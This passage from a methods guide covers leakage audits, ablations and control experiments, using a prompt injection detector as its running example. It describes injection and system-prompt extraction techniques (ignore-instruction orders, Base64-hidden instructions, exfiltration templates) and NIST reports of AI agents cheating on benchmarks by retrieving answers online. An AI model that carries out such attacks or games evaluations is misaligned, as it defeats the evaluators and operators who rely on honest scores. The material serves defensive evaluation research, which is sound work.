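For text, the elements are usually shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used windows of five tokens (words or parts of words) and flagged a test post if its similarity to any training post exceeded 0.8. With 209,820 training posts and 26,228 test posts, an exact comparison would involve 5.5 billion pairs. The study therefore used MinHash, which estimates the similarity from short signatures:

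1. Split each text into shingles.
2. Turn every shingle into a number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with other hash functions, 128 in all, to get a signature of 128 numbers.
4. Count the share of positions at which two signatures agree. This share estimates J.

The method works because the smallest number across the two texts is equally likely to come from any of their shingles. The signatures agree at a position when that number comes from a shared shingle, which happens with probability J. With 128 positions and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.035.

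Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two texts only if they match on every number in at least one band. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b, where J is the similarity of the two texts. With 16 bands of eight numbers, it compares 95% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but only 6% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

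In the running example, a threshold of 0.8 would miss prompts from the same template. A 24-word prompt has 20 five-word shingles. If two such prompts differ only in two words that are far apart, such as the document to steal and the address to send it to, they share 10 of 30 distinct shingles, and J is 0.33. The prompts would have to be at least 94 words long for J to reach 0.8. With three-word shingles, J rises to 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch them but would also produce more false matches between prompts that merely share common phrases. A paper should therefore state the shingle length and the threshold.

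No threshold reliably catches paraphrases. The mental-health dataset contains reworded versions of original posts. MinHash removed the nearly identical ones but left other paraphrases in place, so the study added a lineage audit, which uses the record of which post each version came from. Researchers who generate their own data can keep this record from the start, which is more reliable than inferring the relationships afterwards.

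### Splitting by group

Once the researcher knows which cases are related, they put each group of related cases entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A group can be cases that share a template, cases that share a source record, or a cluster of near duplicates. If case A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one cluster.

Jeon and colleagues built a training corpus of 563,216 prompts and responses from only 9,968 source prompts by sending the same harmful questions to 16 language models, often with several attack techniques. If they had split the rows at random, a classifier could have learned which questions tend to get harmful answers and recognised those questions in the test set. They therefore kept all rows with the same question on the same side of the split.

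A case can also belong to more than one group. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract confidential text from a language model. Each attack combines an attack template with a protected text, so the study has one test set with new templates, one with new texts and one where both are new.

With real attacks, the groups may be unknown. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, probably contains many sites built with the same phishing kit (ready-made software for fake sites), but usually nothing identifies the kit. Its test set excludes any site that was too similar to a training site. Whether a shared kit counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count related cases as leakage if the claim is about data related in the same way. A test with familiar kits is therefore fair for a claim that a detector recognises familiar kits, but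 not for a claim about new ones.

Researchers can measure the effect of related cases by running the test with both kinds of split. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, found that the row-wise split overstated the accuracy of its simpler text classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. A baseline that ignores the text had nearly the same accuracy with both splits, as expected, because repeated texts cannot help it.

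The difference between the splits can also be very small. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activity whether it had been fine-tuned on correct or incorrect answers. Grouping by question lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by at most 0.019. But on paraphrases of the same questions, the AUROC fell to near chance. The small difference ruled out one kind of leakage, but it didn't show that the classifiers had learned anything general.

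In the running example, suppose the team trained its detector on other prompts from the same 20 templates. The 95% detection rate then applies only to new prompts from those templates. To get a group-wise score, the team can retrain the detector five times, each time leaving out four templates and testing on their prompts. Each test prompt is then scored once, by a detector trained without its template. The team should keep the false positive rate at 0.5% throughout. It should also train the row-wise detector on a random four fifths of the attacks, so that both versions are trained on the same number of attacks.

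Suppose the group-wise detector catches 324 of the 400 attacks (81%), while the row-wise one still catches 380 (95%). The number of missed attacks then rises from 20 to 76. The interval calculated earlier, 83% to 99%, does not include 81% because the calculation accounted for similar outcomes within a template but not for training on the same templates used for testing.

The harmless prompts need the same treatment if several of them come from one source. A split by template may also be too lenient, because different templates can share an opening or a type of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) used a random split in which 70.1% of the held-out prompts have the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, and the classifier scored 100%. Some tests therefore withhold whole attack types.

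### Preprocessing, features and tuning

Many detectors need preprocessing, such as scaling each measurement by its average and spread. If the researcher calculates these from the whole dataset, the training data contains a little information about the test cases. To prevent this, the researcher fits each step on the training cases and then applies it unchanged to the test cases. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the steps have to be refitted each time. Feature selection and oversampling, which adds copies or variants of rare cases, must also use only the training cases. Oversampling before the split can put a case in the training set and its copy in the test set.

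A feature can also reveal the label. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In CIC IDS 2018, the timestamp similarly revealed the label. Deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the field, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that researchers justify each feature.

For prompts and agent tasks, the auditor should search the exact text sent to the model for hidden identifiers, such as case numbers, template names, file paths and words like "poisoned". The auditor can also test whether a simple classifier predicts the label from only the length, case number and position of each prompt. If it beats chance, at least one of these features reveals information about the label. The auditor should also search the grader's input, because the name of the condition helped decide the outcome in Ahmed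 and Abbas's experiment.

Testing features one at a time is not enough. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents an auditing package for the programming language R, reports that scanning several features together found leaks that screening them individually missed. Its audit also compares the score with scores on shuffled labels and searches for duplicates, and the paper concludes that no single check is sufficient.

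Tuning the detection threshold, other settings or the random seed on the test set is also leakage. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared this with other kinds of leakage by adding one error at a time to a correct procedure on up to 2,047 datasets. The table gives the average effects.

| Error | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling and similar steps fitted on all data | Less than +0.005 |
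| Replacing categories by their average label, calculated on all data | +0.021 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Choosing the best of 10 configurations on the test set | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |
| Ignoring time order (14 datasets) | +0.023 |
| Ignoring groups (one dataset) | +0.01 |

Fitting a scaler on all the data, a mistake textbooks warn about, made almost no difference. Choosing the best result on the test set had a large effect, especially with little data. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.084 with 200 rows, but only 0.005 with 10,000 rows. Duplicates mattered most for models that can memorise single cases, such as decision trees without a size limit.

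The figure of 0.040 for choosing a configuration is harder to interpret. Roth's correct procedure picks a configuration at random, so part of the difference is a real improvement from finding a better model. At the typical dataset size, Roth attributes about 90% of the effect to chance and 10% to better models, but this relies on an untested assumption. When there was only one configuration, with nothing to choose, the leaky procedure scored 0.021 lower on average. Chance is unlikely to produce an average that far from zero over so many datasets, so the two procedures probably differ in some other way too.

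The effect of ignoring time order also varies. For credit card fraud, it added 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full dataset of 284,000. Roth used 92 datasets of currency prices as a control, since past prices should not help predict future ones, and found an average effect close to zero.

Roth's data is all tabular, and the main experiments include no neural networks or text. The small effect of ignoring groups comes from a single dataset on advertising clicks, so it is weak evidence about prompts made from templates. The ranking does suggest that an auditor with limited time should start with duplicates and choices made using the test set.

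### Benchmark cases in pretraining data

The benchmark may be in the text used for a language model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers rarely disclose this text in full, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of leakage.

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small language model for code, to find vulnerabilities in three datasets, and repeated the training with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the test set added to the training data. Adding 20% raised F1 by 0.08–0.11, and F1 continued to rise almost linearly as more was added. This pattern is consistent with the model memorising the leaked cases and improving little on the others. But the model saw the leaked cases, with their labels, ten times shortly before the test, so a case that occurs once among trillions of words of training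 data may have much less effect.

The best protection is to use only test cases from after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the cases fall on both sides of the cutoff, Evertz and colleagues recommend comparing the scores. A lower score on the newer cases suggests leakage, but those cases might simply be harder. Testing a model with a later cutoff can help to show which is true, because its score should also fall at the first model's cutoff if the newer cases are harder.

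Synthetic cases can contain leaked material even when they are new. Planted bugs can copy historical flaws, and a language model that writes test prompts may repeat attacks from its own training data. The date of the source material therefore matters as well as the date of generation.

If all the cases are older than the cutoff, the researcher can probe for memorised text by giving the model the first half of a case and asking for the rest. Evertz and colleagues did this with PrimeVul, a dataset of vulnerabilities from well-known open-source projects. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 functions and on 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match.

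Evertz and colleagues conclude that leakage is unlikely for PrimeVul. Finding no matches in 100 attempts makes extensive memorisation unlikely, since it puts an upper bound of about 3% on the share of samples a model could complete. But a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. They also found no trace of the projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but they searched only the snapshots used for GPT-3, which came out in 2020. The result is still a reason for caution about the 27 papers in which they considered leakage likely, because PrimeVul's sources were also public and the probes found no matches.

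Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a particular text was in its training data. One method measures perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, report that this method is about 40 to 50% accurate on programming benchmarks, no better than guessing, because common code is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. Their own method also considers whether the model's code passes the tests and how closely it resembles the reference solution. It identified more than 65% of 108 programming problems known to be in the training data of StarCoder-7B. Because it missed the rest, a negative result does not show that a benchmark was absent from the training data.

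On its first attempt, StarCoder-7B solved the benchmark problems that overlapped with its training data 4.9 times as often as the other problems. Part of the gap could exist because the overlapping problems were easier. Comparing overlapping and non-overlapping cases is still useful when the training data is known. In *BenchGuard*, Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models that detect vulnerabilities and found that the inflated scores disappeared on records that did not overlap with the training data.

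### Answers and grading code within reach

An AI agent with internet access or the ability to run code can find the answers during the test. NIST describes agents that found the corrected version of a program in its code history, and others that looked up benchmark answers online. When one evaluator blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent wasn't told the rule, because the score no longer measures the intended ability.

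METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that year looked for information about the scoring, apparently more to understand how it worked than to steal the answers.

Before the test, the auditor should list everything the agent can read or change, including files, websites, stored results and the grading program. Afterwards, someone has to read the logs. In a review of 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models.

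Spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. If one run in 100 involves cheating, a check of 50 runs has a 60% chance of finding none. NIST therefore suggests using AI tools to search all the logs and encourages evaluators to describe their review methods. These tools also make mistakes, so a person should check the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest.

### Publishing the audit

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model info sheet, a 21-question form in which researchers explain why each type of leakage does not affect their result. An answer is most useful when it includes the method used to check for leakage, the number of cases flagged, what the researchers did with them, and the score before and after. The baby-recording study, for example, removed 65 suspicious test clips and repeated the whole evaluation.

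The paper should also report a null finding and describe the search. "No duplicates" means little if the researcher searched only for identical files. To show how sensitive the search was, the researcher can plant some known near duplicates in the data and report how many the search found.

A paper should also report the checks that the researchers could not do. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a large archive of time series, marks each dataset's split as leaking, clean or unknown, depending on whether there is evidence that related series are on both sides of it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, compares splits by person with ordinary random splits and names the methods and models for which it did not complete the comparison.

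An audit of the running example could look like this, with invented findings.

| Route | What the team did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and near duplicates | Hashed all prompts, then compared three-word shingles at a threshold of 0.5 | Clean between templates, many matches within them |
| Shared templates | Left out four templates at a time | Leaking: 95% detected with known templates, 81% with new ones |
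| Preprocessing | Fitted the vocabulary on training prompts only | Clean |
| Features that encode the label | Searched the exact inputs for identifiers | Leaking: template numbers in 12 prompts; removed, score unchanged |
| Tuning on the test set | Chose the threshold on validation prompts and ran the test once | Clean |
| Future information | Looked for the dates of the attacks behind the templates | Unknown: nobody recorded them |
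| Pretraining data | Asked the developer of the underlying language model | Unknown: not disclosed |
| Answers within reach | Confirmed that the detector has no tools or internet access | Clean |

The abstract should therefore give 81% as the detection rate for new templates from this generator, and could add the 95% for known ones. The team does not know what the underlying model was pretrained on, so even the 81% may include some attacks from its pretraining data. Writing new templates after the model's cutoff would reduce this doubt, provided they do not copy older attacks.

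## What do ablations and control experiments rule out?

A leakage audit can establish that a detector catches 81% of attacks from new templates, but not why. That result may come entirely from an older component even though the paper attributes it to a new one. To test this with an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces one part of the system and measures how the score changes. A control experiment tests the measurement itself, using a run whose correct outcome the researcher knows beforehand. A paper needs both, because an ablation on a faulty test only measures how much each part adds to a meaningless score.

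### Two parts, four configurations

Suppose a detector has two optional parts, A and B, and catches the following shares of attacks.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| With A | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On its own, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.12. If the two effects simply added up, the complete detector would score 0.92. It scores 0.85, and the shortfall is the interaction:

interaction = 0.85 − 0.80 − 0.82 + 0.70 = −0.07

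A negative interaction usually means that the parts partly duplicate each other. For example, both might catch prompts that contain an order to ignore earlier instructions.

A common design removes one part at a time from the complete system. Here, removing A lowers the score by 0.03 and removing B lowers it by 0.05, so both look minor. Removing them together lowers it by 0.15, because each part compensates for the other's absence. If two parts are identical, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and a careless reader might drop both.

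Removing one part at a time can also overstate how much the parts contribute. If one part decodes Base64 text and another looks for instructions in the decoded text, removing either one loses the whole gain, so the two losses add up to twice the gain the two parts produce together.

Some of the −0.07 arises because a detector that already catches 80% of attacks has less room to improve. The basic detector misses 30% of attacks. A catches a third of these and B catches 40%. If they did so independently, the complete detector would miss 0.30 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 12%, and score 0.88. The actual score is 0.03 lower, so A and B catch more of the same attacks than they would if they were independent. Readers can make this calculation only if the paper gives all four scores.

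Averaging a part's effect over the two orders in which the parts could be added gives a single number for that part, called its Shapley value. This is (0.10 + 0.03)/2 = 0.065 for A and 0.085 for B, which add up to the full gain of 0.15.

Testing every combination of k parts takes 2^k configurations, or 1,024 for ten parts. A smaller design tests each part alone and removes each part from the complete system. For ten parts this takes 22 configurations, including the complete system and the system with no parts. If a part's effect differs greatly between the two tests, that part interacts with at least one other.

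The researcher should test all configurations on the same cases and report paired intervals for the differences. *PAC Studio Machine Learning* (2026), which describes software for analysing physics spectra, uses this design for its ablations. The researcher should also report an interval for the interaction. For each attack, the researcher takes the outcome with both parts, subtracts the outcomes with A alone and B alone, and adds the outcome with neither. The researcher then averages these values and resamples whole templates to get the interval. If each configuration were tested on a separate set of 400 independent attacks, the 95% interval for the interaction of −0.07 would run from about −0.15 to +0.01, and pairing usually narrows it.

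### When to retrain and retune

Switching off a part of a trained system measures how much that system relies on it. The rest of the system has learned to work with the part, so the score may fall sharply even if a system trained without it would do just as well. To support a claim that the part is necessary, the researcher should retrain everything that depends on it without it. Switching the part off without retraining is the right way to test what happens if it fails during operation.

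After removing a part of a detector, the team often has to change the detection threshold as well. Suppose the removal lowers all of the detector's scores, so at the old threshold recall drops from 81% to 70% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the team then lowers the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.5% again, recall might rise to 79%. In that case, the part adds 2 percentage points of recall at that false positive rate, not 11. The team should spend as much effort tuning the reduced system as the complete one.

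### An ablation of a prompt injection detector

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested two additions to prompt-shield, an open-source prompt injection detector. The baseline has 26 detectors that search for fixed text patterns. The first addition, sequence alignment, adapts a method used to compare genes. It matches a prompt against 187 known attack phrases, allowing for synonyms and extra words. The second, a style detector, looks for abrupt changes in writing style, which could mean that an attacker has inserted text into someone else's document.

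Munirathinam ran all four configurations on five public datasets and on a synthetic set of 80 documents. The table gives attacks detected / false alarms.

| Dataset | Baseline | With alignment | With style | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (60 attacks, 56 harmless) | 1 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| NotInject (339 harmless) | – / 3 | – / 13 | – / 3 | – / 13 |
| LLMail-Inject (1,000 attacks) | 978 / – | 980 / – | 978 / – | 980 / – |
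| AgentHarm (176 harmful, 176 harmless) | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 |
| AgentDojo (35 attacks, 97 harmless) | 17 / 11 | 18 / 14 | 17 / 11 | 18 / 14 |
| Synthetic (30 attacks, 50 harmless) | 24 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

On the synthetic set, F1 is 0.889 for the baseline and 1.000 for the other three configurations. Removing either addition from the complete system does not lower F1, although either one alone catches all six attacks that the baseline missed. Testing only the removal of one part at a time would therefore have made both additions look useless. The set also cannot show which addition is better, because each achieves a perfect score on its own.

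The six extra detections may be weaker evidence than they seem. The 30 attacks combine six kinds of document with five styles of malicious instruction. If the baseline missed one style in all six kinds of document, the extra detections are closer to one observation than to six.

The style detector has no effect on the public datasets because it skips texts shorter than 100 tokens, and most of their texts are shorter than that. An ablation that shows no effect can therefore mean that the component never ran, so a paper should report how often each component was active.

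Munirathinam used the same threshold in all configurations. Alignment clearly helps on deepset, but it raises the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. It would be fairer to loosen the baseline's threshold until the baseline also produced 13 false positives on NotInject, and then count its detections.

Munirathinam acknowledges knowing what the two additions measure when building the synthetic set, and later tested them on 50 new documents. In 30 of these, the attack matches the businesslike tone of the surrounding text. The style detector alone caught none of the 30 and raised two false alarms. The complete system, without an optional language model classifier, caught 22 and also raised two false alarms. Munirathinam takes this as evidence that the parts complement each other. But the paper gives no score for the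 baseline alone on these documents, so readers can't tell how many of the 22 detections came from alignment. The style detector contributed none of them and may be responsible for both false alarms.

Removing a component can understate how much it detects, as happened with the optional classifier. In a test of 20 short attacks designed to evade the style detector, the complete system blocked all 20, and the classifier flagged each one. Removing the classifier reduced detections by only six, because other components caught the remaining 14.

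How much a component helps can also depend on the test set. The detector in *The Model's Tell* adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's input. A small classifier then computes a risk score from the probability the language model assigns to each word of that sentence. One ablation drops the added sentence and uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input instead. The table gives the AUROC for two of the eleven models.

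| Model and version | Attack templates seen in training | New attack templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the sentence | 0.989 | 0.977 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without it | 0.954 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, with the sentence | 0.978 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, without it | 0.998 | 0.744 |

With familiar templates, the sentence seems to help little on Llama and even to hurt on Gemma. It helps only with new templates, presumably because the last words of the input are enough for the classifier to recognise an attack template it has already seen.

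### Negative controls

A negative control is a run in which the effect should be absent. The simplest is a rule that flags everything. In the running example, where 40% of the prompts are attacks, this rule has an F1 of 0.57. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa's (2026) report on their own prompt injection detector, the same rule has an F1 of 84.44% because about 73% of the cases are attacks. An F1 of 85% on that data would therefore be almost no evidence that a detector works. A naive detector, such as Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector, is a stricter negative control because it can reveal artifacts as well as an uneven mix of cases.

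Each negative control can rule out only the explanation it was designed for. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applies several such controls to large pretrained models that make diagnoses from EEGs (recordings of brain activity). In one dementia task, simple hand-made features had an AUROC of 0.734, while the best of five pretrained models reached 0.677. In a separate run of this task, one of the models scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones, so pretraining cannot explain its performance there.

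In seizure detection, the same model scored 0.793 with pretrained weights and 0.691 with random ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the score. But a stronger set of hand-made features reached 0.739, and the 95% interval for the paired difference between the pretrained model and these features runs from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points. The model's advantage over simple methods therefore remains uncertain.

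For prompt injection, a good negative control replaces the malicious instruction with a harmless one of similar length and leaves the rest of the email or web page unchanged. A detector that still raises an alarm is responding to something else in the text. Deleting the instruction is a weaker control because it also changes the length and layout.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, measures the strength of evidence by a ratio:

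Λ = Pr(result | claim true) / Pr(result | claim false)

A control that only switches the generator off can make the evidence look too strong, because it underestimates how often the detector flags harmless text. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The ratio of these rates is 190, so an alarm seems to be strong evidence of an attack. But if the detector also flags 30% of the attack templates after the team has replaced the malicious instructions with harmless ones, the ratio for those texts is only about 3.

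In injection tests on AI agents, the researcher also runs the same tasks without any injection and scores them with the same endpoint. Any "successful attack" in these runs is a false positive, either because the endpoint is wrong or because the ordinary task already involves the action the attacker wants. The paper should report the false positive rate next to the attack success rate.

### Positive controls and placebo runs

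A test may find nothing because it cannot detect the problem. A positive control checks for this by planting a signal that the test must detect. *bioLeak* includes an example for leakage testing, using simulated data whose predictors are mostly noise. A correctly trained model has an AUC of 0.54 on this data. Adding a feature calculated from the labels raises the AUC to 0.92 with the same split between training and test cases, which shows that the procedure can detect this kind of leak.

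In an attack test, a suitable positive control is to run a known working attack on an undefended agent. With such a control, Ahmed and Abbas might have discovered much earlier that none of their planned attack texts had reached the models.

The planted signal should not be too obvious, because a grader that detects a million-dollar transfer may still miss a password hidden in a web address. Planting signals of several strengths shows roughly where detection begins to fail. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), which describes a system for medical evidence, runs well-established relationships through its procedure as positive controls and unrelated pairs as negative controls. It measures its rate of false findings as the share of unrelated pairs that come out as significant.

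A placebo run repeats the same pipeline, changing only the random seed. The differences between placebo runs show how much the score can change because of the seed alone. If removing a part lowers the score by 3 points, but two runs of the complete system often differ by 3 points, the ablation does not show that the part affects performance. If the drop from the ablation is larger than all 19 independent placebo differences, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

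Placebo runs can also reveal that the complete system received more effort than its ablations. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose seeds alone cause a standard deviation of one point. A team that reports the best of ten runs for its complete system and a single run for each ablation will then measure an average gain of about 1.5 points from a part that does nothing. This is the seed picking that Roth measured, applied to only one side of the comparison.

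Stable scores across seeds do not make a test valid. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeated tests can agree closely because every split has the same flaw, such as records from one patient in both the training and test sets.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers often shuffle the labels as a negative control. This should destroy any relationship between the cases and their labels, so a score above chance suggests leakage or an error. Which problems the control can detect depends on what the researcher shuffles and whether they retrain the model.

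Goehausen and Sousa scored the predictions their detector had already made against shuffled labels. This must give a chance result on average, however bad the leakage. Let p_y be the share of cases that are attacks and p_ŷ the share that the detector flags. After the shuffle, any flagged case is an attack with probability p_y, so the expected precision is p_y. Any attack has been flagged with probability p_ŷ, so the expected recall is p_ŷ. F1 is then about

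2 × p_y × p_ŷ / (p_y + p_ŷ)

which is the formula in their report. Nothing in it depends on how the detector arrived at its predictions. A detector that had memorised every answer in the test set would also fall to chance, so passing this control proves nothing about leakage.

The F1 under shuffled labels is 84.44%, exactly the score of the rule that flags everything. The report treats this as an upper bound on chance because the share of flagged cases was unavailable. But that share can be estimated from the recall and false positive rate the report gives elsewhere, and the formula then gives a chance F1 of 71 to 73%. The shuffled score may be higher because the software chose a new threshold after the shuffle, since flagging nearly everything gives the best F1 when the labels are random.

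The AUROC under shuffled labels is 0.5146, which the report describes as chance level. If the control used all 12,111 cases, the standard error is about 0.006, and a random shuffle would produce an AUROC this far from 0.5 only about 1.4% of the time. This is another reason to repeat the shuffle many times and report the spread. It is not evidence of leakage, because this control cannot detect leakage.

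The software can also retrain the detector on shuffled labels, but the report gives no results for this version. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to use published AI models, recommends retraining on shuffled labels when a score is higher than expected. The AUROC of the retrained model should be close to 0.5.

Retraining on shuffled labels can reveal that test labels have leaked into the pipeline. Suppose the software picks the 20 words that best separate attacks from harmless prompts, but mistakenly uses all 1,000 prompts, including the test set, to choose them. After the shuffle, it will pick words that happen to match the shuffled labels in both the training and test sets, so the score will stay above chance. The check works only if the researcher shuffles the labels before the first step that uses them and repeats every later step.

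However, shuffling labels row by row does not reveal duplicates shared between the training and test sets. If every test prompt has an exact copy in the training set, a model that memorises its training data gets every test prompt right with the real labels. A row-by-row shuffle gives each prompt and its copy unrelated labels, so memorising the copy no longer helps and the score falls to chance. Giving both copies the same shuffled label reveals the duplicates, because the model again gets every test prompt right.

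Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, developed this kind of group-wise shuffle for medical data with many records per person. In one simulation, they generated records for 20 people, 13 of them labelled as patients, with no difference between patients and the others. A classifier had an AUC of 0.80 when the training and test sets contained records of the same people. After they shuffled the labels by person and retrained it, the median AUC was 0.77, so almost all of the apparent success came from recognising individuals. When they kept all of each person's records in the same set, the AUC with the real labels was 0.57, which was compatible with chance for so few people.

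Real data can be as bad. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers that recognise Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. With voice recordings of 22 people, the AUCs under group-shuffled labels centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of them, so the classifier had apparently learned little or nothing about the disease. With data from a finger-tapping task, the AUCs under shuffled labels were also high, but the real result was higher than nearly all of them, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

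In the running example, suppose the 600 harmless prompts come from 30 source texts with 20 prompts each. The team can shuffle by group as follows:

1. Choose 20 of the 50 groups (20 attack templates and 30 harmless sources) at random and label all their prompts as attacks. Label all other prompts as harmless.
2. Split the prompts row by row, as in the test under suspicion, and repeat the entire pipeline, including training.
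3. Record the AUROC and start again with a new shuffle, at least 19 times and preferably several hundred.

If the AUROC under group-shuffled labels is typically 0.9, the detector can reach that level just by recognising templates. With a group split, the AUROC under shuffled labels should average 0.5. A score slightly above 0.5 is harder to interpret. In another simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, the median AUC under group-shuffled labels was 0.55 even though individuals had no distinguishing traits beyond the difference between patients and healthy people.

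A more direct control measures how well a model can score by recognition alone. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a classifier only to identify people, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named, which gave an AUC of 1.000 for depression. Similarly, the team could train a model to identify each prompt's template, then look up whether that template is an attack.

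The number of shuffles also matters, because a single shuffle is a weak basis for deciding whether a gain passes or fails a shuffled-label control. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), a study of software that chooses laboratory experiments, checked whether each of its gains also appeared with shuffled labels. Every gain from one method, k-means, failed this control, but the false gain did not reappear in three further shuffles. These gains still count as failures under the rule fixed in advance.

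The table summarises what each version can find.

| Problem | Existing predictions scored | Retrained, shuffled by row | Retrained, shuffled by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated step uses test labels | Missed | Found | Found |
| Copies or shared templates on both sides of the split | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A file name or other fixed feature records the true label | Missed | Missed | Missed |
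| All attacks share an artifact of the generator | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Shuffling the labels misses the last two problems because the file name or artifact matches the true labels, not the shuffled ones. In Zare's results, a simple classifier identified which of two datasets an EEG came from with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five models. Under shuffled labels, the average fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. The classifier passed the control, but it may have recognised the equipment or the preprocessing instead of anything about the patients.

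### The controls in The Model's Tell

*The Model's Tell* reports a shuffle with retraining, a more demanding control than the one in the Gate AI report. For all eleven models, the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The paper subtracts any value below 0.5 from 1, so even chance gives an average slightly over 0.5. The paper concludes that its classifiers did not memorise specific samples and that nothing contaminated the evaluation.

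This conclusion is too broad, because the labels were shuffled row by row. One of the four test sets deliberately reuses the attack templates and protected texts from training. The control's AUROC was at most 0.52 there too, so the control does not detect shared templates. The test set with new templates and new protected texts provides better evidence against memorisation, because the AUROC with the real labels was still at least 0.94.

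The paper's other control replaces the sentence about disclosing the system prompt with an unrelated one. With "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together.", the AUROC on new templates and texts fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.64–0.83 across nine models. With "The capital of France is Paris.", it was 0.74–0.86.

The wording of the sentence therefore matters, as the paper argues, but much of the signal remains when the sentence doesn't mention disclosure. This may be partly because the harmless cases are ordinary search queries from Natural Questions, while the attacks are instructions made from templates. The signal might reflect that difference in form whatever the added sentence says. A stricter control would use harmless instructions in the same form as the attacks, such as a request to convert a shopping list into Python code.

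### The other Gate AI diagnostics

Goehausen and Sousa run a long list of further checks with every release of their detector.

| Diagnostic | What they do | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped folds | Keep near duplicates together and compare F1 with that of ordinary folds | Small gap |
| Adversarial validation | Train a classifier to tell training cases from test cases | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Training and test scores | Compare F1 on training cases and held-out cases | Small gap |
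| Length bias | Correlate the detector's score with the length of the prompt | Correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Threshold transfer | Find the threshold that gives each dataset the same false positive rate | Small spread |
| Share of attacks | Compare each dataset's share in training and testing | Ratio near 1 |
| Agreement between classifiers | Calculate Cohen's kappa for the detector's internal classifiers | Well below 1 |
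| Feature permutation | Scramble one feature at a time and measure the drop in F1 | None; a large drop means that the feature matters |
| Leave one dataset out | Train on the other datasets and test on the missing one | No limit given |
| Conflicting duplicates | Look for the same prompt with different labels in several datasets | People review and relabel them |
| Replay | Run the pipeline twice with the same seed | Identical output |
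| Paraphrases | Reword prompts and compare the results | No limit given |

The report promises precise pass criteria, but for most of these checks it doesn't give a number that counts as failure, so the results can be read generously. For example, it describes the thresholds chosen in the five folds as tightly clustered, though they range from 0.20 to 0.65. The threshold may have little effect on F1, which differs by only 0.2 points between folds, but the false positive rate could vary much more.

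Some of the checks are also easy to pass. Adversarial validation looks for differences between training and test cases, but random folds differ only by chance. If every attack carries the same artifact, it appears in both the training and test sets, and the AUROC stays near 0.5. The length check is more useful because it tests for a particular artifact and sets a limit that a detector can fail to meet.

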